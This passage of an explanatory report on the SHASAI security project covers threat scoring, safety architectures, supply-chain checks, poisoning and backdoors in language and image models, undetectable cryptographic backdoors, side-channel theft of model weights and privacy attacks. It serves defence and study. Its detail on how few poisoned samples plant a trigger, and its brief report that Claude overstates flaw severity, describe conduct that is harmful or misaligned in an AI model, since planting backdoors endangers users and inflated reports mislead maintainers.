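| Manipulated image, if the attacker can copy a published pattern | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | Severe | 5 |

The score for false commands assumes that the vehicle checks cryptographically who sent each command. Without that check, the attack might take a proficient attacker a few weeks. The total would then fall to 15, which is medium, and the risk value would rise to 4.

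Of the other two threats, the jammed link ranks higher assuming the attacker has to develop a pattern, but the manipulated image ranks higher if a working pattern is already online. The points scale exaggerates the difference, because an attack that takes four weeks gets 4 points for time and one that takes five weeks gets 17.

Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on hardware. They scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a vehicle's software check at start-up. The attack scored 27, rated very low, for the first person to attempt it. For people who copied the published method, it scored 11, 15 or 21, depending on their access to the vehicle, so the same attack received every rating on the scale. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, had already concluded that no single value can express the effort of attacking a model in a self-driving vehicle, so they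 used four.

For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou propose giving a product no credit for resistance that nobody has tested. If the same rule applied to models, the manipulated image would score 5 until tests justified a lower number. The rule is cautious, but it would put most of the threats to a product with many untested parts near the top of the list. In this example, spending a few weeks testing printed patterns on the real camera would probably be better than continuing to debate the score.

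### Three design patterns

A threat analysis protects a system only if someone acts on it. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) reviews earlier methods and finds that they stop at goals, requirements or design patterns, and leave the settings to whoever builds the system. SHASAI's patterns would therefore have to be fairly specific to be very useful. CORDIS doesn't list any, but three well-known ones suit products like those in the trials.

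The first is isolation, which means keeping the model apart from functions that could cause harm. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried it on a small wheeled rover. They split the rover's processor in two with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into several. One side ran the neural network on an ordinary Linux system with internet access. The other had no internet access and controlled the motors, the safety checks and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

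The separation added almost no delay. More than 99 percent of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the two sides in 10 microseconds or less. To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the speeds that the network could request. The protected side slowed the rover whenever it came too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The researchers concede that this might not count as a proper cyberattack, and the test did not include an attempt to break through the hypervisor.

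Isolation makes a product more complicated to design. The team needs people who understand hypervisors, and it has to assign every camera and network port to one side or the other. Isolation also depends on the hypervisor and the chip beneath it being sound, which is one reason for secure boot, a check of the software each time a device starts. It fails if the protected side acts on every model output without checking it, because wrong answers can still cross the boundary.

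A *takeover* design, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, deals with wrong answers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller such as a model, a simpler controller that engineers can show to be safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The rover also used this design. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

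The main drawback is false alarms. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and large safety margins at the sides would have stopped the rover repeatedly, so Nesti and colleagues kept them small. Timing can also be tight. In a second experiment, the system had to balance a pendulum with 4 milliseconds for each correction, and the slowest correction took 3.98 milliseconds.

Takeover fails when the monitor doesn't notice the problem, or when conditions go beyond those for which engineers have verified the safe controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that such verification covers only a defined range of conditions. The pattern also requires something safe to switch to, and here SHASAI's three trials differ a great deal:

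- On the cutting machine, stopping the blade is nearly always safe.
- The delivery vehicle may cause a collision if it stops in traffic. In one of Brettin and colleagues' driver models, braking half as hard cut the collision rate from 49 to 19 percent at a two-second reaction time. But the vehicle then needs more room to stop and may hit something in front of it.
- For the communication aid, stopping is itself the harm. The backup would have to be another way to communicate, such as a push-button switch or a printed letter board.

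The third pattern is to use redundant sensors, preferably of different kinds. A printed image may fool a model that uses camera data, but it does not change the distance that a lidar measures. In the example above, an attacker would have to fool both, which would make the image attack harder but would not protect against the jammed link.

Extra sensors cost money and use power, and engineers have to decide what the system should do when readings conflict. If there are only two sensors, a conflict shows that one is wrong but not which. Redundancy also helps little if the sensors share a weakness. If two cameras feed the same model, it will probably make the same mistake with both, and thick fog can impair both cameras and lidar.

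Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, recommend checking a vehicle's GPS position against other satellite systems and landmarks that its camera recognises. But they cite a study in which fake GPS signals, timed to match the vehicle's movement, steered a self-driving vehicle off course despite redundant sensors. The attack was easier when the vehicle was accelerating or moving fast, so a slow delivery vehicle may be less exposed.

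### How far analysts agree

Risk scores are of little use if competent analysts score the same threat very differently. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested how closely analysts agree on threats to AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. One person first scored the threats. Eight experts from universities and companies then each rated 15 threats from a set of 25 by answering detailed questions, and the researchers calculated severity from their answers. In 111 of the 120 ratings, the severity fell in the same band as the first person's score.

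Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but with so few threats the plausible range is 0.52 to 0.98. The task was also easier than a real assessment because the researchers had already specified the setting and described the threats, so the experts did not have to find them. Analysts may well differ most in which threats they find.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security measures from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 percent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7 percent. They differed mostly over measures that the documentation described but the software did not clearly enforce. On a four-level scale, a one-level difference can decide whether a developer acts on a risk.

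The choice of scoring method can affect the result more than the choice of analyst. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares four established systems for scoring ordinary software flaws and finds that they mostly agreed less than chance would predict. Some disagreement is natural because the systems measure partly different things. For example, one estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, while another mainly rates its severity.

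### Are the scores just guesses?

Analysts can agree on a score and still be wrong about the risk. The points in the worked example measure what an attack would require, not how many people want to carry it out. An easy but pointless attack can therefore score as highly as one that criminals attempt every week. Critics can fairly call the scores organised guesses if there is no data on how often attacks happen.

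Some evidence for this view comes from *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, in which Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared an expert ranking of risks to language models with 6,639 reported incidents. Both help lead the project behind the ranking at OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Agreement was weak, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it may have been no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, ranked first among the experts but 12th in the incident data.

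The incident data also has serious problems. The authors used language models to sort the incidents, and in one category only 13 percent of the labels were right. They could not estimate how many cases of data and model poisoning the sorting had missed, so they ranked that risk by expert vote alone. New threats take time to show up in the records. One recent attack, which tampers with an AI agent's stored memory, ranked fourth in the expert vote but 16th in the incident data.

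Poisoning is among the main attacks that SHASAI wants to detect, so its partners can't expect good frequency data soon. A ranking can still guide their effort if they use it for decisions that remain sound when the scores change. In the worked example, the vehicle needs a second kind of sensor and a safer response to a lost link, whichever of the two threats ranks higher. Work on false commands can wait as long as the cryptographic check is in place and works.

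A fixed cut-off is much harder to defend. A developer who treats every risk of 4 or more and accepts the rest would ignore the manipulated image under one assumption and make it the top priority under the other. Analysts could instead record a range of scores, the assumptions behind it, and the events that should reopen the decision, such as the publication of a new attack. SHASAI could test this method cheaply by giving the same product to two teams and comparing their lists of threats and their scores.

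## Third-party code, poisoned data and backdoored models

A company that builds a cutting machine or a delivery vehicle writes only part of the software in it. It takes the rest from others, mostly as open-source libraries, and may also use their training data and pretrained models. CORDIS describes SHASAI's checks on this material as tooling for a "secure supply chain". Developers have long checked third-party code for known flaws, but checking third-party data or models for tampering is much harder, and the tools for code help little.

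### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists each component in a product, usually with its name, version, supplier, licence and *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the component's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The list also shows which components depend on which, because a library the developer chose may bring in dozens of others the developer has never heard of. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make such a list compulsory for most products with digital elements.

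The list becomes useful when a tool compares it with a catalogue of known flaws. The main public catalogue is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. Suppose a cutting machine sends data to the factory's control room through open62541, an open-source library for a protocol common in industrial machines. CVE-2026-63559 is a high-severity error in that library that can let data be written to the wrong part of memory. The tool would:

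1. read the library's name and version from the bill of materials;
2. look up the catalogue's records for that name;
3. check whether the version is in the range that a record lists as affected;
4. report any match, with its severity and the version that fixes it, if there is one.

Each step can go wrong. If a programmer copied some of the library's code into the machine's own code without listing it, the tool finds no match. If the machine never uses the faulty function, the tool still raises an alarm, though the flaw may do no harm. The catalogue also has overlapping entries. Anthropic, an AI company whose models found the open62541 error, lists a second CVE number for the same finding, so one repair would clear two alarms.

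The tool can't find flaws that nobody has reported. SHASAI therefore also promises to scan the software itself for errors.

Newer formats for bills of materials have fields for models and datasets, such as the base model a developer started from and the data used to adapt it. A matching hash shows that the company has the same file its supplier published. But checking the list against a catalogue of known flaws mostly fails, because CVE covers software and hardware, and there is no comparable catalogue of poisoned datasets and backdoored models. In the fish-cutting example, the bill of materials would list the online photo collection with the right name, version and hash, and no tool would flag it. Once someone had found the tampering, the company could still use the list to find every product trained on that collection.

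Some model files can also contain ordinary program code, which runs when a developer opens the file. The tampered models that ENISA described on hosting sites appear to contain such code. A scanner has a fair chance of finding it, but a clean scan is not evidence that the weights are safe.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

The CVE catalogue gained over 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, according to a count by the American security firm VulnCheck (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by 14 November, more than double the 48,150 in the whole of 2025.

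Attackers exploit few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4 percent, so a doubling of the total means roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700. Google's researchers use a much narrower count, which is also rising, with 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, in *Google*).

The people who maintain open-source projects have to repair many of these flaws, often unpaid. The best public figures on how they are coping come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model since April 2026 so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code with its own models and publishes the results. On 2 November they stood as follows:

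| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws has a patch. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck analysis that gives a much lower number, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in the eight weeks after 8 September, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and the number of fixes rose by 15.

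Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference between the counts of 217 and 629. VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make quietly in their own products. Some flaws remain unpatched only because they were reported recently, but the backlog is long on either count.

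Many of the reports are also wrong. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had 34 such reports published. By VulnCheck's count, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. An analysis that VulnCheck cites found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

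Language models have become much better at finding software flaws since SHASAI's proposal was due in November 2024, which weakens the case for another tool that finds them. At the start of 2025, models found under 20 percent of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym, and in 2026 they found over 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Open-source projects that sign up for that service get free scans. Anthropic describes its own capacity to check findings by hand as the bottleneck.

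The maker of a cutting machine now probably needs more help sorting alarms than generating them. A SHASAI tool could show which of 200 alarms concern code that the machine actually runs, and so which updates are urgent. The maker also needs a safe way to install updates in the factory, because a library's patch doesn't protect the machine until it is installed.

### How a model learns a backdoor

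In the fish-cutting example, the attacker never touched the company's software. Ordinary training created the backdoor from 300 tampered photographs.

During training, a model that uses only the fish to place the cut is wrong by three centimetres on every tampered photograph. It can remove that error by moving the cut left whenever a green clip is in view. This extra rule adds no error on the remaining 49,700 photographs, because none of them contains a clip. Training favours any change that reduces the total error, regardless of whether the attacker or the company wanted it.

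In the finished model, the backdoor rule is usually spread over many weights that also help to place normal cuts, so an engineer cannot point to a separate part as the backdoor. One odd photograph would probably change those weights too little to have an effect, so the attacker needs enough examples for the model to learn the rule.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more data.

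Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the training data of each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

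The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text, or about one word fragment in 600,000. Clean data did not dilute the attack, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

The team found a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. A small company is much more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch, so this result may be more relevant to SHASAI.

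One person could easily write 250 web pages, but getting them into a developer's training data is harder. The number should not be applied to photographs of fish, because the study covered only language models and producing gibberish is simple to learn. As with language models, though, a developer who adds more outside data probably should not count on it to dilute the poison.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

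In some cases more clean data helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, with no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

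The researchers repeated the experiment but added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy then answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training alone does not explain this. Training on only the original 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the larger mixture, still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

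The effect also appeared in models that learned from old and current bird names, and in a small image classifier:

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
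| Reading other digits as a 7 | A white patch in the corner | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The image classifier is the closest of the three to SHASAI's products. Its poisoned examples were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. The added clean examples were the same digits with no patch and the correct labels. The researchers then tested whether the patch also made the classifier misread 5, 6, 8 and 9.

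Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on simple regression, which is simplified here with invented numbers. Let T be the credit the model gives the task (continuing a list of numbers) for the German, and G the credit it gives the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so the examples require only that T + G = 1. Training also tends to favour small weights. If the task is a signal three times as strong as the name, it needs only a third of the weight for the same credit. Training therefore tends towards the split that minimises (T/3)² + G², which is T = 0.9 and G = 0.1. An everyday question about Michael contains no list of numbers, so only the 0.1 applies and the model answers in English. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which pushes T down to 0. G must then be 1, so the name alone is enough to make the model answer in German.

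This also fits the findings of Souly and colleagues. All their models trained on plenty of clean text, so the training data always contained the contrast between clean and poisoned text from which a model learns to rely on the trigger.

Clean data does not strengthen every kind of poison. The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data did not create a backdoor by itself. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answered in German 74 percent of the time in one run with 100,000 poisoned lists, even without clean data.

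The result is a problem for anyone who checks data in separate batches. A company might train a trial model on a suspicious batch, see nothing unusual and add the batch to its own photographs, which would supply the missing contrast. Reading the examples one by one might not help either, since a list of numbers looks harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. SHASAI should therefore test its poisoning detector on complete training sets, mixed as a developer would mix them, and should also test the models trained on them.

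### Three ways to look for a backdoor

The tool searches for a possible trigger, a small change to the input that has a suspiciously large effect on the output. For the fish-cutting model, it would start with a few hundred clean photographs and an arbitrary patch of colour, then adjust the patch step by step to push the cut as far to the left as possible on all the photographs at once. If a patch the size of a thumbnail moves every cut by three centimetres, something is probably wrong. Well-known tools such as Neural Cleanse work roughly like this.

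The method suits small, fixed triggers like the clip. It works less well on triggers without a fixed form, such as a writing style or an unusual sentence structure. It can also raise false alarms, because models without a backdoor learn shortcuts too. If all the photographs of large fish happened to show a blue tray, a patch of the same blue might move the cut even though nobody had tampered with anything.

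*Inspecting internal activity.* A model computes thousands of intermediate values when it processes an image. A tool can record these values for every training photograph and look for a group of photographs whose values differ from the rest. Photographs with a clip should form such a group, because the model has to detect the clip to respond to it. If the tool finds the group, an engineer who looks at the photographs will probably notice the clip fairly quickly.

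This check finds both the backdoor and the poisoned data, but it needs the training data, which suppliers of pretrained models often keep private. It works less well when there are very few poisoned examples or when they closely resemble the clean ones.

A tool can look for backdoors by analysing a model's weights, the numbers in the model file, without running the model. One approach is to train hundreds of small models, half of them with backdoors, and then train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. The user then needs neither the training data nor any sample images. But the classifier learns only from the models its developers made, so it may fail on a model with a different structure or a new kind of attack.

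For all three methods, a buyer needs to know two rates: how many backdoored models the tool catches, and how many clean ones it flags by mistake. SHASAI has published neither. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose companies scan 1,000 pretrained models and 10 of them have a backdoor. These figures are illustrations, not measurements:

| Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
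|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| 60% | 1% | 6 | About 10 | 38% |

A detection tool that misses four backdoors in ten but rarely flags a clean model may be more useful than one that misses one in ten but raises many false alarms. These figures are hypothetical, and no single published rate could replace them, because a rate holds only for the models and triggers tested. An attacker who reads the published results can choose a different trigger. SHASAI's partners could address this by having one group plant backdoors and another look for them without knowing the method, and by reporting the results separately for each type of trigger.

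### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can build some backdoors that no efficient method will find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested.

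In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which covers practically any computation that someone could finish for a large model.

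Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions:

- The trainer can add a check for a digital signature to any existing model. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the answer changes. Someone who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers will not find a single input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, as much of internet security already does. It does not cover a defender who can open the model file.
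- The trainer can hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed training method correctly but tampers with the random numbers at its start, hiding a pattern in them. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some on which modern encryption relies, are too hard to solve.

The second construction would be more serious for SHASAI, because the project's detectors will probably have access to the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two fairly simple types of model, built on random features or on a single layer of random units. A camera model in a delivery vehicle would normally have many layers, all adjusted in training, so the proof does not cover it, but that does not mean the model is safe. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work that planted cryptographic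 backdoors by writing directly into a model's weights.

To use either construction, an attacker must control the training or be able to alter the finished model. The attacker in the fish-cutting example could only add photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably leave traces, because methods that examine a model's internal activity already find some.

Kaneko proved a related result for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attacker can't teach the model a rule that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct. If 300 labelled photographs are enough to teach the company's model the rule about the clip, a defender with 300 photographs of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. Consistent with the theory, none of the backdoors in Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to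 9 billion weights both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

The defender must, however, already have labelled examples, including some that set off the backdoor. The fish processor has no triggering examples before the attack, but afterwards it may have hundreds of camera images of ruined fillets. The result is therefore more useful for investigating an attack than for screening a model before use. Kaneko also treats detection as a separate problem. A company can know that a trigger could be worked out from the right examples without knowing whether its model has one.

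SHASAI can still do useful work despite these theorems, because many attackers will use simple methods that a good detector can catch. But the partners should not present a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor, especially if they have no other reason to trust whoever trained it.

### Retraining and signed records

A company can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. The cheapest way is to keep training the model on data the company trusts and hope the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues tested this on a language model that switched from English to German when its input contained a trigger. The attack worked almost every time at first, then weakened slowly over at least 1,700 rounds of clean training. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged.

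This is consistent with the finding that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues stopped training the model on poisoned examples. A company that retrains a model has to leave out the suspicious data, because adding clean data to it may make the poisoning worse.

Further training has two other weaknesses. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can make the signature-based backdoor survive it, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the backdoor is gone. Training a new model from scratch on trusted data is much safer because the new model inherits nothing from the old one. This would usually be too expensive for a large pretrained model, but a model that finds the cutting line on a fillet may be small enough to make it affordable.

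*Signed provenance* is a record of where a model came from. The developer lists the data, code and base model used, adds a hash of each file, and signs the record with a private key. Customers can use the matching public key to check that the developer signed the record, and the hashes to check that their copy of the model is the one it describes. The check reliably detects if someone has swapped the model on a download site, with practically no false alarms, which no backdoor detector can match.

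A signature shows who vouches for a model, but not whether they are honest or careful. In the fish-cutting example, the company would have signed its own backdoored model in good faith. The record would help the company trace the poisoned photographs later, much as a bill of materials would. It offers little protection against a dishonest trainer, beyond identifying who to hold responsible.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger kind of record, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training method. To stop the attack on the random numbers, the customer could supply those numbers or several independent parties could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the customer already knows which method to ask for, and it would not reveal poison in the agreed data. They also suggest adding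 random noise to each input while the model is in use, but this depends on knowing roughly how large a change the attacker will make.

| Approach | Fish-cutting attack (poisoned photographs) | Model swapped on a download site | Dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor detector | May find it | May find a backdoor in the new model | May miss a well-hidden backdoor |
| Further training on trusted data | May weaken it | May weaken a backdoor in the new model | The trainer can prepare for it |
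| Training from scratch on trusted data | Removes it | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem |
| Signed provenance | Helps only to trace it afterwards | Detects the swap | Identifies the trainer |

The developers of SHASAI's cutting machine may well do best to photograph the fish in-house and train a small model on those pictures. The delivery vehicle is harder, because a model that recognises pedestrians in every kind of street needs far more data than most small firms can collect. Its developers will probably start from a pretrained model. They should choose a supplier with signed records, still scan the model, and keep the independent sensors and safety checks that would limit the damage if the scan missed something.

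## Hardened hardware, model theft and attestation

When a company sells a cutting machine with an AI model inside, the customer gets the model too. A model in a data centre normally stays behind locked doors. Customers can only send it inputs and read the answers, and the provider can limit how many inputs each customer sends. A rival who buys the cutting machine can open it, attach instruments to the chip and run it day and night. The rival can also buy a second machine to practise on, so breaking a few circuit boards hardly matters.

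Outsiders can physically reach all three of SHASAI's trial products, and a thief could steal the entire delivery vehicle. The partners promise hardening, intellectual property protection and attestation, but CORDIS lists no method for any of them.

### How a chip gives away a weight

A chip's power use can be a side channel because it varies with the data being processed. Chips store numbers as ones and zeros, and many chips use slightly more power to handle a number with more ones in it. Someone who knows the inputs can use this difference to work out a secret weight.

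Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a weight that is either 5 or 7:

| Input | Result if the weight is 5 | Result if the weight is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, in binary 101 (two ones) | 7, in binary 111 (three ones) |
| 3 | 15, in binary 1111 (four ones) | 21, in binary 10101 (three ones) |
| 5 | 25, in binary 11001 (three ones) | 35, in binary 100011 (three ones) |

If the weight is 7, the chip uses about the same power for all three inputs. If it is 5, the chip uses the least power for input 1 and the most for input 3. A real measurement also picks up everything else the chip is doing, so the attacker records the power use over many runs and looks for the weight that best fits these recordings, called *traces*. The same signal appears in the chip's weak electromagnetic emissions, which a small probe can detect from outside the circuit.

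### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and two colleagues used electromagnetic emissions to copy whole neural networks. They held a probe over each of two microcontrollers, the kind of small, cheap chip that runs household appliances, while it processed known inputs. One of the colleagues, Stjepan Picek, is Radboud University's contact for SHASAI.

They started with the network's structure. Each multiplication left a recognisable pattern in the recording, and so did each activation function, the step that turns a unit's total into its output. The researchers could count the units by eye. The functions also took very different times, from about 6 microseconds on average for the fastest to about 814 for the slowest in the 2018 preprint, *CSI Neural Network*. The team then worked out the weights layer by layer, using each recovered layer to calculate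 the inputs to the next.

The copies were almost as accurate as the originals. A network that read handwritten digits was right 98.16 percent of the time and its copy 98.15 percent. For a network that classified colour photographs, the figures were 78.47 and 78.11 percent. None of these networks were protected against side channels, and all were small by today's standards.

Later researchers moved on to faster chips. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a 3-dollar sensor on a graphics card's power cable to work out the structure of the neural network the card was running. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for modern models on Nvidia's graphics processors. Their target was a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of a type common in robots and cameras. They also picked up signals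 from a desktop graphics card through glass from 100 centimetres away, but they describe this part as exploratory.

Fast chips do many multiplications at once, which masks the signal from any single weight. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a highly parallel chip that worked for the simplest kind of image filter but became harder once the filter had two channels.

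Recovering some weights is also far from stealing a working model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Batina, who has worked on such attacks, co-wrote the paper. The simulated attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, but 5,000 to get a working copy of an image classifier with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For a classifier with 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing time alone cost over 5,000 dollars.

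Deep models are harder to copy because each layer discards detail. In the later layers, many intermediate values are zero or hardly change from one input to the next. A weight that only ever multiplies zero has no effect on the chip's power use, so no number of traces will reveal it. (It also has no effect on the model's answers, so the thief can do without it.)

With realistic noise, the attack failed from the first layer. After 12.24 million traces, it had exactly recovered about a third of the 864 weights in a trained model's first layer and under 2 percent of the weights in its second.

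This is more reassuring for the owners of large models than for SHASAI, because a model that places cuts on fish may need only a few layers. It may also store its weights as whole numbers to save memory, as Batina's photograph network did. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point numbers, the computer version of scientific notation, and they think whole numbers may be easier to attack.

A thief may not need the whole model either. In the same study, the researchers kept the first layers they had recovered and trained the rest themselves. This took less training data than training from scratch, and evasion attacks they developed on the partial copy worked better against the original. Horvath and colleagues point out that some developers adapt a public model by changing only a small set of weights, so a thief has to extract only those. The developers of the delivery vehicle could well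 build its pedestrian detector that way.

A rival would probably try simpler methods before measuring the chip's power use. If the machine stores its weights unencrypted, the rival may be able to copy the file. Otherwise, the rival can run a few thousand fillets through the machine, record where it cuts and train a new model on the results. Protecting the chip against power measurements wouldn't prevent either method, so SHASAI's partners should secure the storage before they pay for more specialised protection.

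### Private data on the device

Access to the device also threatens the people whose data the model has processed. Attackers often use inference attacks to find out whether the training data included a particular person's data. This can work because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on than on new ones.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists several attacks that model theft makes easier, including working out whether a particular person's data was used to train the model. Suppose a company trains a word-prediction model for communication aids on messages from 500 users. Someone who suspects that a neighbour was one of them could enter a sentence the neighbour once wrote and check whether the model predicts it unusually well. One sentence would be weak evidence, but 50 might be convincing. A stolen copy of the model makes this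 much easier because the attacker can test any number of sentences and read exact probabilities that the product may not display.

Emissions can also reveal what someone is doing at that moment. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and placed a probe on the underside of the board, at the processor. They identified with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression", the model was writing. A second method also covered words they had not recorded in advance. In 67 percent of cases, it put the right one among its top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possible words and word fragments. They could also reconstruct the rough meaning of what the user had typed.

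The laboratory conditions made the attack much easier. The sensitive word always came second in a two-word reply, the researchers had fixed the processor's speed, and a signal from the board marked the right moment in each recording. A real attacker would not have that signal, but could practise on an identical device beforehand.

If a communication aid uses a local language model to suggest words, its emissions might reveal part of what the user is saying. But anyone who can hide a probe inside the device can probably also read its screen, and old messages in unencrypted storage are likely a bigger risk. The surest way to prevent inference attacks is to leave users' messages out of the training data. A developer who needs them can add carefully measured random noise during training, a technique called *differential privacy*, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

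### Faults and flipped bits

In fault injection, a brief drop in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned software. The start-up attack that Breier and Hou scored earlier used fault injection.

A program can cause some faults without any special equipment. A memory chip stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program rapidly accesses one row many thousands of times, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Researchers call this *Rowhammer* and have studied it for years in the main memory of ordinary computers.

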